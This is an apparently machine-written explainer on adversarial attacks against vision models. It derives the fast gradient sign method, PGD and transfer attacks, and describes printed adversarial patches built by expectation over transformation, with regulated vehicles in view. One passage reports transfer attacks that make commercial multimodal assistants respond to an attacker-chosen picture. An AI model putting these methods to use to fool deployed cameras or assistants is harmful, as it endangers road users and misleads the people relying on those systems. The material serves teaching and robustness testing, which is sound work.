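# Fast gradient sign attacks and adversarial patches: what they show about vision systems in regulated industries

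## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and safety assurance

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model misjudge it, though a person would still judge it correctly. The best-known examples are photographs. A change too slight to notice can make an image-recognition program label a school bus an ostrich, and a printed pattern placed in a camera's view can have a similar effect. Research on such images grew rapidly from 2013, at first to understand what these programs learn. It gained practical importance as makers of cars, medical devices and aircraft began to use the same kind of program in regulated products. Two common attacks are the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel of an image slightly, and the adversarial patch, which changes one region by any amount.

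### From pixels to a label

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, with one brightness value per pixel. A colour photograph needs three values per pixel (red, green and blue), each usually a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers often rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so a step of 1 on the original scale becomes about 0.004.

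A classifier is a function that takes in this list and returns a score for each class in a fixed set, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters or weights. A last step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is called its confidence. Answers given with 97 percent confidence are not guaranteed to be right 97 times in 100, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found that networks gave wrong answers to altered images with high confidence.

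Suppose a camera has only three pixels, with values 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and a classifier is used to detect whether they show a stop sign. It multiplies the values by the weights 4, −2 and 1, adds the results and subtracts 1, which gives a score of 0.8. The logistic function converts this score into a probability of 0.69 for "stop sign". The loss measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, which is 0.37 here if there really is a stop sign. The loss is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one.

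The gradient then gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. In the toy case, the rates are −1.24, 0.62 and −0.31. Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.012, while brightening the second by the same amount raises it by about 0.006. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, adjusting them to lower the loss while the images stay fixed. An attacker instead changes the pixels to raise the loss and leaves the weights alone. Both gradients come from the same quick calculation, so anyone who can train a network can also attack it.

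A classifier gives one answer for a whole image. A car also has to know where things are, so it typically uses an object detector, which marks many rectangles in the image and gives each a class and a confidence. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object that is there, and an appearing attack makes it report one that is not. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) rate detectors as harder to evade than classifiers, because the attack has to succeed in several rectangles of different sizes. A successful attack on a classifier is therefore only weak evidence that a detector is vulnerable.

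### The discovery of 2013

Researchers showed in 2004 that small edits could get messages past simple spam filters. In 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues) tested an assumption that most people in the field took for granted, that a network which classifies an image correctly will also correctly classify all nearly identical images. Surprisingly, the best image classifiers of the day had the same weakness as the spam filters, and had it for nearly every image.

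"Intriguing properties of neural networks" treats the search for adversarial examples as an optimisation problem. Given an image *x*, a classifier *f* and a wrong label *l*, the goal is to find the smallest change *r* for which *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. This is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so the paper uses a numerical method that trades the size of *r* against the loss for the wrong label. The method produced the wrong label for every image tried, in all the networks studied. The paper shows ordinary pictures that AlexNet, a photograph classifier, labelled "ostrich" after the change. The average distortion over 64 such images was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, or less than two steps out of 255.

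Random noise harms a classifier much less than changes computed to fool it. On MNIST, an average change of 0.058 per pixel, computed for one small network, made that network fail on every image, while random noise about five times as large made it fail on 5 percent. Even under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, the classifier got 51 percent right.

The altered images also sometimes fooled networks that had played no role in making them, an effect known as transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Images altered to defeat one network fooled a differently built network trained on the same half 26 percent of the time, and a network trained on the other half 6 percent of the time. When they enlarged the changes to an average of 0.1, those figures rose to 98 and 43 percent, compared with under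 3 percent for random noise of the same size. This is evidence against the idea that each network merely has its own accidental flaws. The team could only guess at the cause, suggesting that the altered images form extremely rare "pockets" that still lie close to almost every normal image.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Definitions of "adversarial example" vary. Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term while co-writing the 2013 paper, argues in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) for defining it broadly, as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. The change need not be small. The attack need not work either, because if only successes counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100 percent by definition. NIST's glossary defines the term more narrowly, as a modified input that does cause an error. For safety-critical products, it helps to add the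 requirement that a person would judge the input correctly. This excludes tricks that would have fooled a person too, leaving the failures that come from replacing a human eye with a model.

When a car hits a bump and its camera captures a blurred stop sign, the classifier may misread a sign that a person might still recognise. This is an ordinary error, because nobody made the blur on purpose. *MagNet* (2017), a paper on defences, likewise says that a classifier's mistake does not by itself make an input adversarial. Blur can also be used deliberately, as an attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation.

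Snow on a sign is likewise an ordinary hazard as long as the weather put it there. If a vandal packs snow over the whole face of the sign, the intent is present, but now a human driver cannot read it either. That is sabotage, and it would have worked just as well before cars had cameras. (A driver might still guess from the octagonal outline, so the answer depends somewhat on which person one has in mind.)

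Adversarial images that also fool people are harder to explain. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered images to fool ten networks at once and showed them to 38 volunteers for roughly a fifteenth of a second. The changes made the volunteers more likely to choose the wrong class. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put the rise in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points, compared with the same changes turned upside down. Veerabadran and colleagues then gave people unlimited time to compare two versions of one picture and asked which looked more like a cat, for example. People's choices leaned the same way as the networks' by a few percentage points.

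In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues (2020) reached a more sceptical result. Once they controlled for the choice of images and of possible answers, agreement between people and networks fell nearly to chance. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because leaning slightly towards an answer in a forced choice is very different from accepting the machine's label. With time to look, people still get most of these pictures right. In an untimed cat-or-dog test, Veerabadran and colleagues recorded errors on 13.5 percent of the altered images, compared with 8.9 percent when the changes were turned upside down. Such pictures therefore mostly remain adversarial examples. However, Elsayed and colleagues warn that a mistake is a departure from the truth, and that if human opinion defined the truth, nobody could ever fool a human. This is rarely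 a problem with road signs, because a sign's meaning does not depend on who is looking.

Suppose someone puts up a convincing but fake 80 km/h sign on a street with a limit of 30, and the car reads it correctly and speeds up. The attack has succeeded without an adversarial example, because the model made no error. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, treat such cases as a sign that research on adversarial examples may be missing something important about the system. Even a perfectly robust classifier would not prevent this attack. Any remedy would have to come from another part of the car, such as a map that holds the legal limit.

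### Threat models

How worrying an attack is depends on what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to change. A threat model specifies these assumptions.

The main distinction between attack goals is whether the attack must produce one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack) or any wrong answer (an untargeted attack). Making a classifier label a stop sign "speed limit 80" is harder than making it give the sign any wrong label.

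A white-box attack assumes full access to the model, including its parameters, so the attacker can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access but can send images to the model and observe its answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model and craft images that fool it, relying on those images to fool the target too, which is known as transfer. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the design of the network but not its weights. White-box access is a strong assumption, and testers make it mainly to see the worst case. Keeping the parameters secret makes an attack harder, but secrecy alone is a poor defence because attackers can still use queries and transfer.

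Two kinds of permitted change matter most for cameras. In the first, the attacker may alter every pixel value by up to a fixed amount, called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon). With a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, a pixel value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108. In the second, the attacker may change one small region in any way but must leave the rest of the image alone. The per-pixel budget is easier to analyze mathematically, but an attacker can make the second kind of change with a printed patch. Evidence that a model resists one kind does not show that it resists the other. For example, a model that withstands every change within a budget of 8 may still fail when someone puts a sticker on a sign.

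Gilmer and colleagues doubt that the per-pixel budget describes many real attackers. They question why an attacker would have to start from a given image and keep the change invisible. Their example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, and the viewers do not mind. This is a good objection where security is concerned, but it has less force against using small changes to study what a classifier has learned, which Gilmer and colleagues accept as a separate purpose.

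### Assurance, safety cases and operating conditions

An attack that fools a classifier shows something about the model, but regulators and safety engineers have to judge the whole product. They call this task assurance, which means establishing justified confidence that a system is safe. They usually do this with a safety case. BSI's *safety case* (2023), an entry in the British Standards Institution's vocabulary for automated vehicles, defines the term as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. The first global rules for driverless vehicles, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, take the same approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

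*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes a safety argument as a top claim divided into smaller claims until evidence supports each one directly. The claim "the car stops at junctions where it must" might rest on one claim about how often the detector finds stop signs, another about the map, and a third about what the car does when the two disagree. Test results for the detector support only the first of these. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a widely used method for building safety cases for machine-learning components, therefore starts from the safety requirements of the whole system. An attack can succeed at the model level, by fooling the classifier on an image, but fail at the system level because the product as a whole still behaves correctly.

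The technical counterpart of a "specific operating environment" is the operational design domain, the conditions in which a driving system is designed to function. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) lists environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, along with features of the traffic and the road. One domain might be controlled-access motorways with slow traffic, fair weather and clear lane markings. The safety case does not cover conditions outside the domain. But a sticker on a stop sign does not change the weather, place or traffic, so a car can encounter one while still inside its declared domain.

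### Safety and security

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses "safety" to mean protection from unintentional harm and "security" to mean protection from intentional harm. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper about a Chinese word that covers both ideas, borrows a version of the distinction from the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby that depends more on the direction of the harm. In their version, safety concerns harm that the system does to its environment, and security concerns harm that the environment does to the system.

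Car safety standards developed around faults and operating conditions. The main one, ISO 26262, covers systematic faults and random hardware faults in a vehicle's electronics, according to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025). A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers functions that work as built but still cannot handle a situation. Engineers can estimate how often a part will break or fog will occur. Deliberate attacks undermine that kind of estimate, because someone who finds a pattern that defeats a camera can print it and put it up on every corner, however rarely it would occur by chance.

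Fooling a car's camera is a security matter because someone is attacking the system, and a safety matter because the car may drive through a junction as a result. A safety mechanism can also give an attacker a new opening. Automatic emergency braking exists to prevent collisions, but anyone who can make the detector report a pedestrian who is not there may be able to stop a car on a motorway.

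## How the fast gradient sign method works

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would fool a network, which required a slow optimisation for every image. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues instead limited how much an attacker may change any pixel value and looked for the most damaging change within that limit. If the loss is roughly linear near the image, their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) can find this change with one gradient calculation.

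### Deriving the attack

Let *J*(*x*) be the loss on an image *x* with its correct label, and let *g* be its gradient, with one entry *g*ᵢ for each pixel value. Suppose an attacker adds a small amount ηᵢ (eta) to each value. The loss then becomes approximately

*J*(*x* + η) ≈ *J*(*x*) + *g*₁η₁ + *g*₂η₂ + … + *g*ₙηₙ

This step, known as linearising the loss, treats a curved function as if it were straight close to *x*. The attacker can do nothing about *J*(*x*), so the task is to make the rest of the sum as large as possible. The perturbation budget lets each ηᵢ take any value from −ε to ε, whatever happens to the other pixels, and this means the attacker can maximise each term separately. Where *g*ᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε. Where it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way the term adds ε|*g*ᵢ| to the loss. For the whole image, this gives

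*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(*g*)

where the sign function turns every positive entry into 1 and every negative entry into −1. As long as the linear approximation holds, no other change within the budget raises the loss by more.

The fast gradient sign method can discard the sizes of the gradient's entries because it caps the change to each pixel separately. Changing one pixel doesn't reduce how much another can change, and moving even an unimportant pixel by only half its limit would raise the loss less than moving it by the full amount. The gradient itself points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest for a given overall length of step, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under a limit on length, a big change to one pixel leaves less room to change others, so the attacker does better by making the largest changes to the pixels that affect the loss most.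 *Teach Me to Trick* (2025) gives the attack for that case, which follows the gradient itself.

In the three-pixel stop sign example, the pixels were 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the gradient of the loss was −1.24, 0.62 and −0.31. With a budget of 0.12, FGSM moves the pixels to 0.48, 0.62 and 0.28. The score drops from 0.8 to −0.04 and the probability of "stop sign" from 69 to 49 percent, so the classifier no longer labels the image a stop sign. If the attacker instead scales the gradient down until its largest entry equals the budget, the pixels change by −0.12, 0.06 and −0.03. The score then falls only to 0.17, and the classifier still labels the image a stop sign, with a probability of 54 percent.

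In practice, the attack must also keep each pixel value between black and white. *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial for the programming library PyTorch, implements the attack as a function of a few lines that takes the sign of the gradient, multiplies it by ε, adds the result to the image and clips every value to the range from 0 to 1.

### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the attack's power with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, as in the three-pixel example. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker moves every value by ε against the sign of its weight. The score then falls by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Lecture notes from MIT derive this result in the same way. If there are *n* input values and the weights' average absolute value is *m*, the fall is ε*mn*.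 Because ε does not depend on the number of pixels, the fall grows as pixels are added.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If the weights have an average magnitude of 0.005 (an illustrative figure) and the attack changes each value by 0.007, each change shifts the score by only 0.000035 on average. All the shifts go in the same direction, so together they move the score by about 5.3.

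Random changes of the same size have a much smaller effect. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, most of the effects cancel out. What remains typically grows with the square root of the number of values, so here it is 0.007 × 0.005 × √150,528, or about 0.014. This assumes weights of equal size; with unequal weights the figure is somewhat larger. The aligned change has nearly 400 times the effect, even though both changes move each value by the same amount.

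Suppose the classifier is 88 percent confident in the right answer, which corresponds to a score of about 2. The aligned change lowers the score to about −3.3, making the classifier 96 percent confident in the wrong answer. The random change moves the original 88 percent by about a seventh of a percentage point. Testing a classifier with random noise therefore reveals little about how it will respond to an attacker.

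If the argument is right, an attack should get much harder when only a few input values may change. Godfrey (2023), in *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example*, tested this on ResNet-50, a widely used photograph classifier, with 10,000 images of 224 by 224 pixels. When the attack could alter only a small random selection of the values, it had trouble finding adversarial examples even with a large budget. This result fits the argument, but it would also fit other explanations in which many small effects combine.

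For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the worst change the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6 percent of ordinary images and 99 percent of images attacked with a budget of 0.25. The attack added the same pattern to every image of a given digit, and to a person that pattern looked nothing like the difference between a 3 and a 7.

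A deep network is not linear overall, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it is close enough to linear for the attack to work, because designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. This is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its FGSM version crosses many separate linear pieces of the network. Still, the attack works whenever the loss rises enough to change the network's answer, even if the linear approximation predicts that rise poorly.

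### The 2014 results

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The "shallow softmax" model in the table is a linear classifier with one score per class. A maxout network is a neural network in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums.

| Model | Images | Budget ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence in wrong answers |
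|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

On MNIST, a budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the distance from black to white, and the change is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that each pixel in a digit basically records "ink" or "no ink", so people can still read the altered version easily. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applies to images after rescaling, so it does not mean a tenth of the brightness range.

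The best-known result used a photograph of a panda and a much smaller budget, 0.007. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3 percent. It labelled the added pattern alone "nematode" with only 8.2 percent confidence, so the pattern is not a hidden picture of a gibbon. On the scale GoogLeNet uses for its inputs, 0.007 is about the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The panda is only one example, so it does not give an error rate for GoogLeNet.

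A network can also be highly confident about images that were not designed to fool it. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a maxout network trained on digits, it gave some digit a probability above one half in 98.35 percent of cases, with an average confidence of 92.8 percent. A radial basis function (RBF) network gives high scores only to inputs near the examples it has learned. FGSM fooled one on 55.4 percent of digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2 percent. The main reason people do not use RBF networks instead is that they do not generalise well.

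All these figures depend heavily on the budget, so an error rate under attack means very little unless the budget is given with it. Inkawhich attacked a small convolutional network that gets 98.7 percent of MNIST digits right. Accuracy fell to 90.6 percent at a budget of 0.1, 55.8 percent at 0.2 and 16.5 percent at 0.3.

### From one step to many

FGSM measures the gradient once, at the original image, and then jumps to the edge of the budget. If the loss curves along the way, the direction that looked best at the start may be a poor one by the end. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking small steps and measuring the gradient again after each:

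*x*ₜ₊₁ = clip(*x*ₜ + α · sign(gradient at *x*ₜ))

α is the step size, and "clip" moves any value outside the budget back to its nearest edge. On the 0-to-255 scale with a budget of 8, FGSM can only change a pixel value of 100 to 92 or 108, or leave it unchanged if its gradient is exactly zero. With the same budget and a step size of 2, PGD can move the value to 102, then 104, then back to 102 if changes elsewhere in the image have reversed its gradient. A single PGD step of size ε from the original image is the same as FGSM.

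PGD became the standard attack after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues studied it in detail in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They started each run from a random point within the budget, so that a bad starting point would not spoil the search. For five images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 such points. The runs ended in many different places, but the final losses for any one image were close together. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The experiment supports this but doesn't prove it, and stronger combinations of attacks do find more errors. In *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), one PGD-trained network kept 54.2 percent accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but 50.5 percent under AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks.

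The effect of the extra steps depends on the network. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack and tested it with a budget of 8. It classified 56.1 percent of images correctly under FGSM, 50.0 percent under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8 percent under 20 steps. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a much wider gap for an ordinary ResNet-50 attacked with a budget of 16. FGSM made it fail on 49.2 percent of images, and ten repeated steps made it fail on 99.6 percent. Someone who tested it only with FGSM might have concluded that it withstood half of all attacks.

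A network can also learn to resist FGSM specifically, which often happens when developers train it on FGSM images. Pan (2026) tracked one such case in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. In a single pass through the training data, the network's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45 to 0.5 percent, while it continued to resist FGSM. *SORA* (2026) describes the same pattern, with accuracy under FGSM rising rapidly as accuracy under PGD drops to zero.

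Pan's measurements help explain the failure. Before the collapse, the one-step attack's direction was similar to the one PGD found, with a cosine of 0.82 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). Afterwards the cosine was 0.00. Changes within the budget could still make the network give wrong answers, but the gradient at the original image no longer pointed towards those changes. Researchers call this gradient masking. Even three steps of PGD were too few to overcome it. The network's accuracy against them was 86 percent, although ten steps could defeat it almost completely.

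A failure under FGSM is therefore much better evidence than a pass. Any image that fools the network is an adversarial example, whatever method produced it, whereas a pass may only mean that one crude search found nothing. Mądry and colleagues give an example from a 2015 paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, which reported 70 percent accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.7. An attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can get 70 percent of them right. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) states the now usual view that FGSM underestimates how vulnerable a network is in the worst case.

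### What FGSM is still used for

FGSM remains common in research because it needs only one gradient calculation per image, about a tenth of the compute of ten-step PGD. This makes it useful for a quick first check. *Teach Me to Trick* describes it as a common baseline for robustness. Many students also first learn about adversarial attacks through FGSM, since the PyTorch tutorial runs the whole experiment in under three minutes.

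The main serious use of FGSM is now in training networks to resist attack, where the computation needed to generate adversarial examples is an obstacle. Pan and Yao compared more than twenty fast training methods, many of them variants of FGSM. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training took 33 minutes and produced a network that was 37.3 percent accurate under AutoAttack. The better of two PGD versions took 117 minutes and reached 50.5 percent. A refined one-step method called NuAT reached 50.1 percent in 49 minutes, so most of plain FGSM's disadvantage in accuracy came from how developers used the single step and could be fixed.

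FGSM also seems to be safer when developers adapt an existing network than when they train one from scratch. Zhao (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, found no sudden collapses in that setting at budgets of 4 and 8. Compared with PGD, FGSM took a quarter of the training time and lost 0.39 percent of robustness at the smaller budget and 1.39 percent at the larger one. In all this work, developers use FGSM to train the network but have to test its robustness with a stronger attack.

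### Why attacks transfer between models

An attacker who cannot compute the network's gradient can attack a surrogate model and hope that the altered image also fools the original network. It often does, and Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation offers a reason. A change raises a second model's loss if it points broadly in the same direction as that model's gradient and is large enough. They argue that models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that raises one model's loss probably raises another's.

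They tested this by making adversarial digits on a maxout network and showing them to a shallow softmax model and an RBF network. On images that had fooled the maxout network, the softmax model gave the same wrong answer 54.6 percent of the time and the RBF network 16.0 percent, largely because the RBF network makes fewer mistakes on these images. When the softmax model was also wrong, it agreed with the maxout network 84.6 percent of the time. When the RBF network was also wrong, it agreed 54.3 percent of the time.

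If errors were spread evenly across the nine wrong digits, they would match about 11 percent of the time, or more often if the models shared a bias towards certain digits. The softmax result in particular adds to the 2013 evidence that models share flaws, though Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linear behaviour did not explain all the shared mistakes.

Combining several models gave little protection either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and combined their predictions. The combined model misclassified 91.1 percent of images designed to fool all twelve networks and 87.9 percent of images designed to fool just one.

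Transfer between networks of different designs is less reliable and depends heavily on the attack. Wang and colleagues computed attacks on ResNet-50 for 1,000 photographs, all with a budget of 16, and tried them on other classifiers. VGG-16 is an older network broadly similar to ResNet-50, while ViT is a vision transformer, which has a very different structure. The figures below give the percentage of altered images that each model misclassified.

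| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| Repeated FGSM, ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| Repeated FGSM with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 |

Repeating the step makes the attack far stronger against ResNet-50 but weaker against the other two. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting: the extra steps exploit details of ResNet-50 that other networks do not share. Momentum, which carries over part of each step's direction into the next, smooths out some of those details. OPS, the strongest attack in this group, goes much further and combines gradients from many randomly transformed versions of the image. The old impression that attacks rarely cross from one type of network to another was partly a product of weak attacks. (The percentages run slightly high, because they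 include any images that a model would have got wrong anyway.)

The choice of surrogate can matter as much as the attack. Mądry and colleagues' resistant CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 87.3 percent on unaltered images. PGD images computed on an ordinary copy of the network reduced this only to 86.0 percent, but images computed on a second copy that had also been through resistance training reduced it to 64.2 percent. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) argues that published tests have underestimated transfer because they used only undefended surrogates. Letting the attacker choose a defended one multiplied the expected loss of accuracy by 3.7 on CIFAR-10 and by about 2 on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. A company that tests its defended model only with attacks computed on ordinary models will probably overestimate the model's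 accuracy under attack.

By 2026 researchers were transferring attacks to the large commercial models that answer questions about pictures. These targeted attacks aim to make a model respond as if it had received a different picture, chosen by the attacker. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed their changes to the pictures on three versions of CLIP, an openly available model that links images with text, without querying the commercial models. Their attack had an average success rate of 77.1 percent against ten leading commercial models, compared with 36.2 and 44.0 percent for two earlier attacks that used the same CLIP models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average of 66.7 percent against five newer models, including Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash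 and models from the GPT-5.6 family.

Success is less clearly defined here than for a classifier, because the model answers in free text and someone has to decide how closely the answer must match the attacker's chosen picture. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) includes some results that count an attack as successful only if its similarity score reaches 0.8 out of 1. By that standard, the paper's own attack succeeded 54.3 percent of the time against GPT-4o but only 17.7 percent against the newer GPT-5.4. M-Attack, which averaged 36.2 percent in Nie and colleagues' tests, scored between 2.1 and 22.4 percent on six commercial models. The comparison is rough because the two sets of targets differ, but a good part of the headline success rates probably consists of answers that only partly match the attacker's picture.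 All of these tests used image files sent directly to the model, which is easier than attacking through a vehicle's camera.

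## How printed adversarial patches work

An attacker who wants to fool a passing car's vision model can rarely edit the images the car records, so the attack has to be printed and placed in the street. The car's camera then photographs it from a distance and angle that the attacker does not control. An adversarial patch, such as a printed sticker or poster, is designed to work despite the effects of printing, distance and angle. It can have any colours and shapes because only its area is limited.

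### What printing does to small changes

FGSM and PGD match the change at each pixel to the gradient at that pixel, which makes them far more effective than random noise. Printing and photographing the image disrupts this match. If the photograph is shifted by one pixel, each change lands on a neighbouring pixel, where the opposite change may be required. Blur mixes neighbouring pixels, so an increase of 4 in one pixel and a decrease of 4 in the next cancel out. The printer also gets some colours wrong, and the camera may not pick up very small differences.

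Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured how many attacks still work after being printed and photographed. They altered photographs to fool Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, and printed them next to the originals on an office printer. They then photographed the pages with a phone, in ordinary indoor light and from roughly straight ahead, and cropped out each picture automatically. The table gives the destruction rate, their term for the share of successful attacks that stopped working after this process. Each figure comes from a random sample of 102 images.

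| Budget ε (out of 255) | FGSM | Repeated FGSM | Repeated, aimed at the least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |

FGSM was the weakest of the attacks on image files but survived printing best. At a budget of 16, Inception v3 classified 36 percent of the FGSM images correctly both before and after printing, compared with 80 percent of photographs of unaltered pictures. Under the repeated-step attack aimed at the least likely class, its accuracy was 1 percent on the files but 60 percent on the photographs. Kurakin and colleagues think that repeated steps produce subtle combinations of pixel values, which printing then disrupts. A further test, using only images on which the attack had worked with high confidence, supports this. Printing and photographing undid 60 percent of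 the repeated FGSM attacks, up from 40 percent, while the share for plain FGSM fell to 5 percent. When the researchers applied distortions one at a time by computer, changes in brightness and contrast had little effect on the attacks, but blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80 to 90 percent of the repeated ones.

So small changes can survive printing, at least when they are fairly crude and conditions are easy. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that these prints faced the camera directly, with only slight variation in light, distance and angle. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with six pictures and an iPhone, and found that printing destroyed ordinary FGSM and PGD changes. FGSM did worse than in 2016, though six pictures is a small sample. Once the attack took account of how the classifier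 responded to the photographed prints, accuracy on the photographs dropped to zero in many cases. The same images worked poorly as attacks when the classifier received them as files.

### Averaging over possible photographs

An attacker can therefore do much better by including the distortion in the calculation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the standard way to do this, called expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for an image *x*′ that does well on average after a random transformation *t*, such as a rotation, a change of size or a change of lighting:

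maximise E*ₜ*[ log *P*(*y* | *t*(*x*′)) ]

Here *y* is the wrong label the attacker wants, *P* is the probability the classifier gives it, and E*ₜ* is the average over the transformations. The full version also subtracts a penalty for visible differences from the original image.

The attacker can't average over every possible photograph, so they estimate the average by sampling. In each round, a program draws new random transformations, applies them to the current image *x*′ and runs the classifier on the results. It then works backwards through the classifier and the transformations to find how each pixel of *x*′ affected the classifier's output for each simulated photograph. It averages those effects and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that helps the attack on average.

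Suppose that brightening one spot raises the log-probability of the wrong label by 0.9 in one simulated photograph but lowers it by 0.6 and 0.5 in two others. The average effect is slightly negative, so the program darkens the spot. If brightening another spot raises the log-probability by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the program brightens that spot. Over many rounds, effects that depend on exact alignment cancel out, leaving a pattern that works from most viewpoints.

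Athalye and colleagues first tested their method digitally, on 1,000 photographs with 1,000 random transformations each. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's label 96.4 percent of the time. They then optimised the surface colours of a model turtle, simulating different viewpoints, lighting, camera noise and printing errors, and 3D-printed it. In 100 photographs of the printed turtle, Inception v3 labelled it "rifle" in 82, gave another wrong label in 16 and labelled it a turtle in 2. A printed baseball, designed to be classified as an espresso, was labelled "espresso" in 59 photographs and labelled correctly in 10.

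The more transformations an attack must withstand, the more it has to change the object's appearance, so an object that fools a camera from every side will usually look odd to people too.

### One patch for many scenes

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, accepted that cost and stopped trying to hide the change. They replaced part of the image completely and averaged over scenes and positions as well as transformations:

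maximise E[ log *P*(*y* | *A*(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*)) ]

The function *A* transforms the patch *p* by *t* and pastes it into the scene *x* at location *l*. Each round of the calculation draws a new scene, location, size and rotation, and changes only the patch's pixels. Because the scene keeps changing, the patch cannot depend on a particular background.

FGSM requires a new calculation for every image and a way to feed the altered file to the model. A patch takes a single, longer calculation, and then anyone can download the pattern, print it and place it in a camera's view without touching the camera or knowing what else will be in the scene. The attacker still needs a model to compute the patch on, either the target or a substitute.

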